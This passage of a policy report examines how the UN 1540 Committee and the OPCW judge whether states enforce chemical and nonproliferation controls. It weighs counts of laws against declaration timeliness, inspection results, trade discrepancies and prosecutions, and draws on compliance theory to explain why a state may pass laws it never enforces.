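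Some export control officials have become openly dissatisfied with this kind of measure. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes a meeting in Manila in March 2026 between the Japanese and Philippine governments and industry. Officials there repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists alone could no longer show whether controls on strategic trade were effective. They also wanted to know how early a system identifies risks and how thoroughly institutions have absorbed compliance procedures. The current matrix has no obvious place to record either.

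### Limits on checking

The Committee could in principle ask for more than laws, since the resolution requires states to "enforce" them. But it depends on the cooperation of the states it describes, and its experts visit a country only when the government invites them. In the year to November 2025 they visited four states to help prepare or review action plans, not to test the states' controls. In 2016 the chair cited the resolution's "preventive and cooperative nature" as one reason for its success.

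A government that expected a poor assessment might stop reporting, which would leave less information for the matrix. Cooperation has brought in nearly every state. By November 2025, 185 of the 193 had sent at least one report, up from 176 in April 2016. But this approach also gives each state a say in the wording of its own matrix and lets it keep the matrix off the website. This doesn't make the entries false, and anyone can look up a statute that the experts cite, but a published matrix is unlikely to record that a law has never been used.

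The experts would also have difficulty checking much more with their current staff. The Security Council raised the group's maximum size to nine in 2012 because its workload was growing. In March 2026 only six posts were filled, or one expert for about every 32 countries, and the other three were still under consideration, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The last full revision of the matrices before the 2016 review took the group most of 2014 and 2015, although it covered only documents and involved no visits to factories or ports.

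Security Council members disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. The Committee must approve any proposal from the group, under a procedure that lets a single member object. The United States wants less of this oversight, while Russia wants the group to work under the Committee's strict direction and accuses others of trying to extend the group's activities beyond its mandate. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. By the annual briefing in March 2026, the Council had not agreed on who should chair the Committee that year, and the United States gave the briefing in the chair's place. The Committee's mandate runs until November 2032, but a proposal to let the experts test how well states enforce their laws would be open to objection from the same members.

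### What the Committee reports about assistance

The Committee tries to match states that want help with states and organisations that offer it, rather than providing most assistance itself. Fourteen states asked for help between 2011 and 2016 and received 45 responses, an average of just over three each. A response is a reply to a letter and may not lead to a training course or equipment. The chair said in 2016 that the results of this matchmaking were not as good as they should be.

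In November 2024 the Committee approved changes meant to speed up its handling of requests and the delivery of assistance. By November 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering assistance, and five new requests had arrived that year. The chair did not report how long those five had waited, or what earlier recipients had done with the assistance they received.

The Committee's other measures of success are also mostly documents and appointments. In 2016 the chair told UN members that direct contact with governments produced "the best results", and cited first reports and voluntary action plans as examples. Since then the number of action plans has risen from 25 to 48, written by 39 states, and by March 2026, 157 states had named a contact person. A plan can be useful because several ministries have to meet to write it, and in many countries that may be the first time customs and the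 health ministry have discussed the subject. But a state can write a plan without carrying it out, and the chair's 2025 briefing gave no figure for plans completed.

Donors may change this. In March 2026, when money was short, the disarmament office met other UN bodies and the resolution's regional coordinators to discuss sharing costs. Participants stressed the importance of "demonstrating measurable results" to keep donors' funding. The newsletter that reports this meeting also covers that spring's assistance. In India, more than 20 officials from nine countries attended a course on trade controls. In Costa Rica, over 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on a national action plan, with German funding. Both events may have been useful, but the newsletter gives only attendance figures and no results.

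## Why a state can pass a law and not enforce it

The country with the ink factory now has its law and its office, but still nobody visits the factory. The officials may lack money and chemists, in which case more assistance should help. Or the government may have accepted the law because it never expected to spend much on it, or passed it mainly to please the donors who asked for it. The OPCW's overview and the 1540 matrices would look the same in all three cases, but another training course is useful only in the first.

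### Lack of capacity

Chayes and Chayes (1993) gave the best-known version of the capacity explanation in *On Compliance*. They assume that governments generally mean to keep the treaties they sign and seldom break them on purpose. They admit that nobody can prove this from data, but defend it as a useful starting point for anyone who wants to improve compliance.

Their argument depends on the difference between a duty to limit what the government itself does and a duty to control what private companies and people do. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide is harder, because the treaty binds governments but the pollution comes from power stations and drivers. A government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and set up a system to enforce them, which takes scientific judgment, competent officials and money.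 The Chemical Weapons Convention contains both kinds of duty. A government can decide by itself not to make nerve agents, but it needs inspectors to find an undeclared ink factory.

Chayes and Chayes accept that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has taken the formal legal steps, even if the apparatus does not work. They also warn against judging too early, since the changes a treaty requires can take years. An authority with no inspectors a year after the law passed may just be new, but that explanation is much weaker after fifteen years.

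Their best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their annual consumption of these chemicals, as the treaty required. A group of experts found that most of the missing reports were from developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. The treaty's members and its secretariat then worked to fix this, with some success.

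Enforcing a law takes coordination between ministries as well as money. The Stimson Center's *Working Smarter to Control Arms and Dual-Use CBRN Material* lists both limited state capacity and bureaucratic "stove piping", meaning ministries that do not talk to each other, as obstacles to trade controls. A customs service and a chemicals office could each be competent and still miss a shipment because neither has the other's records.

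Lack of capacity is an imperfect explanation because it is partly a choice. Chayes and Chayes themselves say that a failure to report can reflect either weak administration or low priority at home. A government that cannot find the money to pay two chemical inspectors may run a large and efficient tax office. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government cannot pay or would rather not, and every government has a reason to claim that it cannot.

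### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agreed that states mostly keep their treaties but thought this proved much less than it seemed to. They gave the example of a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after the school board cuts rehearsals, because it has switched to easier music. The board may wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, states may comply well because they choose not to sign treaties that would be hard to keep.

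Downs and colleagues call the missing variable "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with a model of two countries that each charge 100% tariffs. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other keeps its word. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will raise its tariffs again for a time. Two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. A deeper cut makes cheating more tempting and needs a longer punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The finding that deeper cuts need longer punishment depends less on the preferences they assume than the exact figures do.

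They use "enforcement" to mean other states punishing a government, rather than a government inspecting its own factories, but the argument also applies to national law. Drafting a bill takes a few officials some months and offends almost nobody, while inspecting factories costs money every year and annoys companies that may have friends in parliament. If no other state objects when inspections don't happen, a government that wants only the reputation of a treaty member has little reason to do more than pass the law.

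Some violations are difficult to blame on poverty. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than announced. In international fisheries, the states that broke the rules were often rich enough to monitor their catches.

Their account of oil tankers is the most useful for anyone designing a measure. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and they discharged roughly three to thirty times the legal amount. The regulators then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. An official in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, but nobody is watching when a ship discharges oil in the middle of the ocean. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate,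 which cost its operator around $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues stress the penalty, while their opponents stress the easier checking. Both changed at about the same time, so the case doesn't show how much each contributed.

One weakness of the theory is that a treaty's depth has to be estimated by comparison with what would have happened without it. The arms agreements at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for punishment, but Downs and colleagues partly discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. They may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if cases that don't fit it can be reclassified as shallow.

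### Copying the look of a working institution

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) study development aid rather than treaties. They ask how governments and donors can spend years on reform and still build so little ability to carry out policy. Part of their answer is "isomorphic mimicry", a term from the sociology of organisations. An office can keep its funding and reputation by doing its job well, or by looking like offices elsewhere that do. Imitation is easier, and donors often reward it because they can see a new law or building more easily than an inspector's competence.

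In the Solomon Islands, a foreign mission to restore order after the violence of the early 2000s left a modern jail and courthouse that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The country had a backlog of 800 cases, but magistrates seldom visited. Mozambique reformed its public finances so thoroughly that it outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a standard assessment. But its marks averaged a B for changes in laws and procedures and a C for what officials did in practice.

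A state may pass a law in good faith and still be unable to enforce it. Mozambican officials said the new laws and systems were part of the problem, because they required skills the ministries lacked and nobody had asked the staff what they needed. Pritchett and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for cases where reformers give a weak organisation the duties of a strong one and it fails as a result.

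Mimicry is possible in treaty work. The OPCW supplies sample clauses, and foreign lawyers will help draft the rest for free, so a ministry could adopt an inspection chapter written for a country with a hundred chemical plants and never use it. But a copied law is not by itself evidence of mimicry. Copying is a sensible way for a small country to write a technical statute, and a country with no chemical industry may never need the inspection chapter.

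Mimicry also doesn't easily explain the 27 parties that had reported no law by July 2025. If copying a law is easy and wins approval abroad, nearly all of them should have done it long ago. It seems more likely that their parliaments and legal drafters were busy with other things, which fits low priority or low capacity better than mimicry.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen after assistance | What would count against it |
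|---|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Inspections begin once the office has staff, training and equipment | A trained and funded office that still does not inspect |
| Treaties that ask for little | The state takes the cheap steps and stops when enforcement becomes expensive or offends industry | Costly enforcement with no pressure from other states |
| Mimicry | Laws, offices and plans appear while donors are watching, and daily work stays the same | Enforcement that improves and continues after the donors leave |

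All three explanations are consistent with assisted states passing more laws, so a donor cannot tell from a rising count of laws which one is correct. The donor needs to know this before choosing between more training, more pressure and a different way of paying for reform. Records of what officials did before and after the assistance would be better evidence. The explanations can also all be true of the same country. For example, a government that cares little about chemical controls will probably underfund the office, and its staff will then find it easier to write plans than to visit plants.

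Rich countries offer a partial test, since they have capable officials. In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, agreed to control exports of surveillance systems. According to *Beyond Economics and Security* (Pryor 2016), the European Union put the controls into effect in 2014 with little fuss. The United States asked for public comment, met fierce opposition from companies including Google and Microsoft, and by March 2016 was planning to propose removing the controls. The American government had plenty of export lawyers, but it faced a powerful industry and critics who feared the controls would damage security research.

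Pryor also compares how the United States, Britain and Japan license exports of sensitive technology to China, and finds that practice differs even where the countries have agreed to control the same goods. She argues that economic and security interests explain only part of the difference, and that other factors also matter, such as how far the defence ministry takes part in the decisions. So capacity is not sufficient for enforcement, though a lack of capacity may still be what holds back a country with one part-time official.

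### What cross-country statistics can show

A dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), tested the capacity and incentive explanations on all UN members from 2006 to 2015. In its regressions, economic capacity and foreign aid were associated with carrying out more of the resolution's obligations, as the capacity explanation predicts. So were security interests, political will and membership of an export control group, which fit better with a government weighing costs and benefits. The dissertation concludes that combining help and pressure would probably work better than relying on either alone.

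The result for foreign aid matters most for capacity-building, and it has at least three possible causes. Aid may have helped governments carry out the resolution. Donors may have chosen governments that were already willing. Governments that depend on donors may also pass the laws donors like, as mimicry predicts. The dissertation also finds that countries tend to resemble their neighbours in how much they implement, and recommends working through regional organisations for that reason, but the resemblance could equally come from neighbours copying each other's statutes.

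It also finds that countries of particular concern, such as those with weapons materials or busy transit ports, had carried out a larger share of the obligations relevant to them than countries in general. Its conclusion that the world is safer than in 2004 does not follow if obligations are recorded as met mainly based on legal texts, as they are in the Committee's matrices. A port covered by excellent laws but with no working scanners would improve the figures without stopping any illicit cargo.

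In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) tried to measure capability directly, using expert ratings of how well governments deliver services and carry out policy. They rescaled the ratings so that Somalia, the worst, scores 1 and Singapore, the best, scores 10. They then assumed that every country started at Somalia's level at independence and calculated its average yearly improvement since. On one index, this gives Myanmar a rise from 1 to 2.5 in the sixty years after 1948, or 0.025 points a year. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. In the 2012 paper, the average for the fifteen weakest countries across three indices is 672 years.

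Pritchett and colleagues call these figures "illustrative arithmetic", not predictions. The ratings are opinions, and the average for the weakest fifteen is 325 years on one index and 1,204 on another. Experts, like donors, may also be impressed by new laws and buildings. But the figures assume that countries started at Somalia's level, and many were better run than that at independence, so the real pace was probably even slower. A three-year programme is unlikely to change a whole state's ability to enforce its laws. A two-person National Authority might improve much faster, but national ratings would not show this.

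Some indices try to include enforcement. The Peddling Peril Index, produced by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, ranks countries by their controls on strategic trade. *Correlating Countries’ Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2022) uses the 2021/2022 edition, which covers 200 countries and concentrates on implementation and enforcement. The index scores legislation and the adequacy of enforcement separately, so a country cannot earn all its points by passing laws, which is a clear advantage over the 1540 totals. However, outsiders can only score what they can find out, so a government that publishes its prosecutions may score higher than an equally strict one that does not.

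The best-known study directly comparing rules with practice is about ordinary business regulation. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, compares how long procedures such as getting a construction permit should legally take, according to the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, with how long managers said they took in the Bank's own surveys of firms. Across three such procedures, the legal figure was a poor guide to what firms experienced. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett argue that where rules are strict and enforcement is weak, firms tend to make deals with officials rather than follow the rules. The study does not cover chemical weapons controls, but a chemical dealer in such a country would deal with some of the same kinds of officials.

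### The case for counting laws

There are still good reasons to count laws. Without a law there is usually nothing to enforce. A legal text is public, and two lawyers can check each other's reading of it. Governments tolerate the method, so they keep sending information. The OPCW and the 1540 Committee have a mandate to ask about laws, whereas any attempt to grade a country's police would provoke a dispute.

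A state usually needs a law before it can enforce a treaty rule, though there are exceptions, such as an old smuggling law that lets customs stop a shipment. A missing law is therefore strong evidence that a state cannot enforce a rule, but having the law is only weak evidence that it does. The total of 130 states with complete laws gets the attention, but the most valuable part of the OPCW's overview may be its list of the 63 states whose laws are missing or incomplete.

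Checking and comparing texts also works well for legal questions. Gibson and Shirazyan used national reports and the 1540 matrices to examine which states apply their weapons controls to acts committed abroad, in a study for the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. The text of the law is the right evidence for that question. This method has less of an advantage when nobody has the text, as with the seven or more parties that have never sent the OPCW any of their legal texts, or when an expert has to decide whether baggage lanes at an airport count as border control.

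Governments' acceptance of the method also matters, because a stricter measure would reveal very little if half of them boycotted it. But they may accept the method because it requires so little of them. They also accepted a more demanding measure, the OPCW's count of on-time declarations, until the OPCW itself dropped it.

The OPCW's mandate gives it a stronger case for counting adopted laws than the 1540 Committee's does. Article VII can fairly be read as asking states to report the measures they have adopted. Resolution 1540 goes further. Its third paragraph, as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, requires states to "take and enforce effective measures" to control materials domestically. That wording allows the Committee to look beyond statutes, but disagreements among its members largely prevent it from doing so.

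### Why the number of violations caught is a poor substitute

If counting laws is not enough, the obvious alternative is to count the violations that an authority catches. Unfortunately the number depends on two things at once:

violations caught = actual violations × detection rate

An authority that catches five offenders in a year may have found half of the ten in the country or 1% of 500. A rise from five to ten is just as ambiguous, since it could come from better inspections or from more offenders.

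Deterrence makes the number of cases a worse measure of enforcement. Suppose 100 companies would break a rule if there were no chance of being caught, and each percentage point of detection deters one of them. With a detection rate of 10%, 90 companies break the rule and the authority catches nine. At 50%, 50 companies break it and the authority catches 25. At 90%, ten companies break it and the authority catches nine. As a country raised its detection rate from 10% to 90%, its cases would rise from nine to 25 and then fall back to nine.

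Real companies will not respond so neatly, because some have never heard of the rules they break, and no detection rate will deter them. Still, above some point, better enforcement produces fewer cases, so a donor who expected the number of cases to keep growing would mark down the most successful authorities.

Governments face the same problem when they monitor each other. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington naval treaty. A list of the violations known at the time would have depended as much on how well American intelligence detected them as on what Japan did.

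Cases also differ in seriousness. One company selling mustard gas ingredients to a criminal is worse than ten sending in a form late, and the late forms are far easier to find. Case counts are easier to interpret with the number of inspections and how the authority chose the sites, since twenty violations from twenty tip-offs suggest something different from twenty in 2,000 routine visits. But estimating how many violations actually occur requires the detection rate, which an authority can best learn by having violations planted and counting how many its inspectors find.

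One well-documented case of a caught violation is better evidence that an authority can enforce its law than any number of clauses, because it shows that someone looked, recognised a breach and acted on it. But the total number of cases is weak evidence of how often the authority enforces the law.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can go wrong once money or prestige depends on it. The clearest example is the World Bank's *Doing Business* index. Each year it ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm, based mostly on written rules and the answers of lawyers and other experts. Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia climb from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and it ranked 28th in the last edition.

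Some of the reforms that governments made to move up the index were useful, such as making company registration quicker. But the comparison by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett suggests that a better legal figure may make little difference to an actual firm. A government that wants a higher rank has good reason to change the rules the index covers, but no particular reason to retrain the officials who apply them.

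WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that staff had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition of the index after pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes raised China's rank from 85th to 78th. The Bank ended the index that September.

The temptation is much weaker with the OPCW and the 1540 Committee, because they publish no rankings and no investor reads their tables. It would grow if donors began to pay by results, and some participants at a March 2026 meeting on funding for resolution 1540 already saw a need for measurable results. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock warn in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* that receiving money and approval without performing better weakens the drive to improve. Donors who paid for each new law would probably get more laws. If they paid for each violation caught instead,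 inspectors would report many late forms, because they could meet their quota from the files without going out to look for violations at factories.

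## What inspection, trade and court records show about enforcement

The OPCW also collects evidence of what governments do once they have a law. Its staff record when each country files its annual declaration, what inspectors find at chemical plants, and whether the trade figures of exporting and importing countries agree. But the OPCW publishes this evidence separately from its overview of national legislation, and mostly as worldwide totals. Readers who want to know whether countries with complete laws also perform better can currently compare only the filing dates with the overview, because the OPCW does not publish the other results by country.

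### Annual declarations

Parties have 90 days after the end of each year to declare that year's chemical activities. In 2024, 102 parties filed a declaration and 76 of them, about three-quarters, met the deadline, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 76 on-time filers in 2025 and 72 in 2026.

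The OPCW has dropped on-time filing from its performance indicators, but it still keeps the count and names the countries. The old indicator excluded nil returns, in which a country reports that it has nothing to declare. Without them, 68 countries filed on time in 2024, 69 in 2025 and 66 in 2026, all below the old target of 76.

The count of on-time declarations is generous in two ways. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), a country counts as on time if any part of its declaration arrives by the deadline, even if the rest comes later. A country that files nothing also does not count as late. In 2024 the OPCW asked eight countries that had declared activities for 2022 but nothing for 2023 whether they still had anything to declare. If all eight did, the on-time share among countries with something to declare was 71%, not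 the reported 77%.

The number of parties filing late fell from 47 for activities in 2007 to 20 for activities in 2023. In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council asked all parties to file on time, but the number stayed between 34 and 44 for the next five years. It dropped to 22 for 2013 and reached a low of eight for 2018, then jumped to 28 for 2019, the year whose filings were due in the first weeks of the pandemic. The five-year delay makes it hard to credit the Council's request alone, and reminders and training may have helped.

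The filing dates for individual countries show that punctuality reveals little about capability beyond the ability to complete a form. In 2025 Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed the deadline by a day, Indonesia by four months and Kuwait by almost a year, yet all five count the same in the total. Singapore, whose government gets the highest marks in the ratings that Pritchett and colleagues used, was four days late. Sudan sent a nil return five weeks early, during a civil war. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) calls allegations of chemical weapons use in that war a serious concern. Sudan's return may still be accurate, since these declarations cover industry and trade, not weapons.

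The filing dates also allow a small test of the OPCW's assistance. In the year to July 2025, it paired the authorities of Kenya, Sri Lanka and Guatemala with more experienced ones. Kenya filed on time in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so it had no room to improve. Sri Lanka did not file on time in 2024 but did in 2025 and 2026. Guatemala was on time in 2024, six weeks late in 2025 and on time again in 2026. Comparing only the last two years might suggest that the pairing improved Guatemala's punctuality, when Guatemala had only returned to its earlier record.

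Three countries are too few to judge the scheme, and it was meant to do more than get countries to file on time. But the OPCW could, at almost no cost, make the same comparison for every country it helps and for similar countries it does not.

### Inspections of declared plants

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", which are doubts that the Director-General would have to raise with the government. Eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention. In 108, inspectors recommended that the country include more information in its declarations. Errors in declarations led to three inspections at plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection.

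The figure of 108 is the most useful of these for judging National Authorities because it reflects the quality of their work, not just its timing. A country can have a complete law and still send in incomplete declarations. The OPCW does not report how serious the gaps were, so a missing address may count the same as a missing product.

The three mistaken visits reveal only plants that were wrongly declared. Inspectors may visit a declared plant and find that it does not qualify, but they do not visit a qualifying plant that the authority failed to declare. These figures therefore do not show that countries over-declare more often than they under-declare.

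Most declared plants seldom see an inspector:

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facilities | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 plants | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 plants | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At this rate, the average plant in the largest group would get a visit less than once every 30 years, and a country with ten such plants would get one about every three years. Even if the OPCW published results by country, it would have to pool many years of visits to show much about a small country's authority.

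The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 inspections covered 39 countries. The Director-General's statement of March 2026 gives the number of inspections for each type of plant but not what the inspectors found. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in some countries might make the 2026 plan impossible. Inspectors seldom take and analyse samples. They did so in 11 of the 241 inspections in 2015 and six of the 200 in 2024.

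Only 80 parties have a plant that the OPCW may routinely inspect. There are no inspection results for the other 113, which probably include many of the small countries that receive legal assistance. Inspections test the declaration, so a good result may owe more to a careful company than to a capable authority. Even an authority that made no site visits could do well if its companies were honest and kept good records.

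### When two countries' trade figures disagree

Trade records cover more countries and offer an independent check because two governments report on the same goods. For each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, the OPCW compares the year's exports declared by one country with the imports declared by the other. A gap above a set threshold counts as a transfer discrepancy. The annual threshold is one tonne for thiodiglycol, the ink factory's solvent, and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

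For trade in 2023, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of 807 transfers above the threshold (70%), involving 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same rate for 2019 (581 of 817 transfers, or 71%) and describes earlier rates as similar. Four years of courses and reminders therefore made hardly any difference to the rate.

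Suppose the country with the ink factory declares that it imported 7 tonnes of thiodiglycol from a neighbour, while the neighbour declares that it exported 12 tonnes to that country. The 5-tonne gap equals the amount the undeclared ink factory uses in a year, but several other events would produce the same gap.

| What happened | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| A dealer imported five tonnes, told nobody and sold them to the ink factory | The importing country finds the dealer's records |
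| A five-tonne shipment left in December and arrived in January | The importer declares five tonnes more than the exporter the next year |
| The exporter declared ten tonnes of a mixture that was only half thiodiglycol | The exporting country corrects its figure to seven tonnes |
| Five tonnes only passed through on their way to a third country | The exporting country changes the destination |
| Someone diverted five tonnes on the way | Police or customs trace the shipment |

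The declarations alone don't show whether a shipment was diverted or arrived the following January. Somebody has to find the shipping documents, and a weak authority lacks the staff to do that.

Transfer discrepancies often have innocent causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* describes drafting errors as one of the most frequent. Officials confuse litres with kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes" to mean one and a half tonnes when the other country reads it as one thousand five hundred. Some countries ask companies to report only large trades, so several small exporters can together pass the threshold without appearing in the national figure. Britain has no minimum for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, so its more thorough reporting will include small trades that a partner country leaves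 out, which contributes to the discrepancy.

One correctly reported shipment can produce three discrepancies. In an example from the OPCW's guidance, the exporting country declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number, while the importing country declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 tonnes and 35.4 tonnes. The weights add up, but the OPCW's comparison produces three unmatched entries. The 567 discrepancies may therefore come from far fewer than 567 mistakes.

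The thresholds also hide real gaps. In another of the OPCW examples, one country declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and its partner declares importing 20. The exporter then discovers that 20 of its tonnes were a different chemical. This reduces the gap from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW stops counting it as a discrepancy even though nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used as weapons in the First World War, so 15 tonnes could matter a great deal. The two countries' figures may also match exactly if a smuggler deceives both governments.

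A falling discrepancy rate would be good evidence that countries were keeping more consistent records, but it would not prove that they had become better at stopping illegal trade. The rate would fall if two governments agreed on common thresholds, or if their officials compared records before filing, even if no one looked harder for undeclared dealers. It could also rise because an authority improved. If the ink factory's country found a dealer whose supplier abroad had also reported nothing, it would declare imports with no matching exports, creating a new discrepancy.

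A better measure would be the share of discrepancies that a country can explain with documents, and how long it takes to do so. The OPCW asks countries for explanations on a standard form, which lets them choose "not identified" if they have checked their figures and found no error. It could also work out which countries have discrepancies with most of their trading partners. If a country's figures disagree with those of ten partners whose figures agree with one another, the error is probably in that country's figures. Both measures need results by country, which the OPCW has but does not publish.

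Trade data can also help identify countries that declare nothing. The declarations for 2023 show 124 parties trading in Schedule 3 chemicals, but by the end of 2024 only 88 parties had declared any activity of their own. At least 36 countries therefore appear in other parties' declarations without having declared anything themselves. Many of them may have stayed under the 30-tonne threshold and owed no declaration. Still, the list would be a sensible starting point for deciding which authorities to help, because it comes from trading partners' reports rather than the countries' own answers to a questionnaire.

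For Schedule 1 chemicals, the figures agree almost perfectly. There were only 29 transfers in 2023, and both governments notified and declared 28 of them. Governments have to notify the OPCW of each one in advance. They can evidently keep matching records when they track single shipments, but doing the same for the 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that crossed borders that year would be a lot of work.

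When 70% of the larger transfers do not match, trade monitoring can give investigators leads but cannot establish where the chemicals went. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical, but a real diversion would be hard to pick out among hundreds of typing errors and late shipments. The OPCW therefore overstated its case when it told the UN that its verification work, including the monitoring of trade, helps to "ensure that scheduled chemicals are used exclusively for purposes not prohibited".

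### What a national report can contain

A government can publish much more about its own country than the OPCW does. The British report for 2025 gives the date of each declaration, the number of organisations reporting in each category since 1997, and the number of OPCW inspections of each type. It also covers licences. Eleven organisations received one for Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025, and two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the five OPCW inspections that year ended with no unresolved issues. The OPCW's worldwide totals would not show this result for Britain, but the source is the government that was being inspected.

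The long series are the most valuable part because they give some idea of coverage, the share of relevant sites the authority knows about. The number of organisations that reported making large amounts of organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. British chemical manufacturing may have shrunk, or some plants may have stopped reporting. The number reporting smaller quantities of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals rose by half, from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012, which seems too fast for new business alone. The authority may have found companies it had previously missed or changed the rules on who had to report.

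The report does not explain either change, so a reader cannot tell whether the industry is shrinking or the authority is weakening. It would help to add a column showing how many organisations the authority added because its own staff found them and how many it removed because they had closed. Figures for national inspections and breaches, which the report lacks, would help even more.

A small country can do all of this. An office of two people that writes to 30 companies a year could report how many replied, how many it visited and what it corrected in a short table.

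### Two prosecutions

In February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies that had shipped isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the necessary licences. Isopropanol is a common solvent in paint and disinfectant, but also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. Belgian customs brought the case. The court fined the companies and gave managers suspended prison sentences. Journalists from the magazine *Knack* and researchers from Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, had also found the trade by searching the UN's public database of imports and exports.

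Isopropanol is not on any of the Convention's three schedules, so neither the annual declarations nor the OPCW's comparison of trade figures would have covered it. The companies needed licences because of the European Union's sanctions on Syria, so a count of prosecutions under chemical weapons laws would have missed one of the clearest recent examples of a state enforcing controls on weapon ingredients. The case also shows the limits of that enforcement, since customs officers had the power to stop the shipments, but the chemicals had been in Syria for years by the time of the trial.

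In the second case, prosecutors did use a chemical weapons law. In 2006 and 2007 a woman in Pennsylvania repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of a former friend, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The victim noticed the chemicals herself and called the local police several times, but they took no action. She then told the post office, and postal inspectors installed cameras that filmed the attacker. Federal prosecutors charged her under Section 229, the law that implements the Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the chemical weapons conviction because it did not think Congress meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault.

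The 1540 Committee's experts cited Section 229 in the American matrix as evidence of both a ban and its enforcement. The court case shows that the police response depended on which agency the victim happened to call. It also shows that judges read the law more narrowly than prosecutors had, which reduced its reach without changing its text. The matrix could not show either of these things.

Customs officers and postal inspectors found the evidence in both cases, and the National Authority, which deals with the OPCW, played no obvious part in the discovery. A donor who assessed only the National Authority could easily overlook the officials most likely to catch an offender.

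### Why such records are rare

Most breaches never reach a court, and most should not. When a Melbourne plant kept filing its reports late, an inspection solved the problem, and a prosecution would have cost far more for the same result. A country with few court cases may be handling breaches sensibly before they reach court, or it may be ignoring them. Only a record of inspections and warnings would show which.

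Prosecutors prefer the charge that is easiest to prove. Someone who brews a poison at home may be charged with attempted murder, and a company that ships chemicals without a licence may be charged under customs or sanctions law. These cases are scattered through ordinary court records, and no office has a particular reason to collect them.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Companies do not want competitors to learn what they buy and from whom, and governments do not want to publicise gaps in their controls. The OPCW even asks officials who email an explanation of a discrepancy to refer to the other country by a code instead of its name. These concerns are a good reason to withhold the details of a shipment, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of discrepancies a country has left unexplained, since that figure would not expose any company's business.

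Treaty bodies ask governments mainly about their laws and do not routinely request inspection, trade or court records. A government that volunteered a list of its breaches would also look worse than a neighbour that published nothing, even though the number of breaches caught is a poor guide to how many occur. Governments would have less to fear from publishing if every party reported the same few figures, such as inspections carried out, breaches found and breaches corrected. Reporting how each breach came to light would also help show whether authorities find breaches themselves or rely on victims and journalists to expose them.

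## What outside assessors find when they visit

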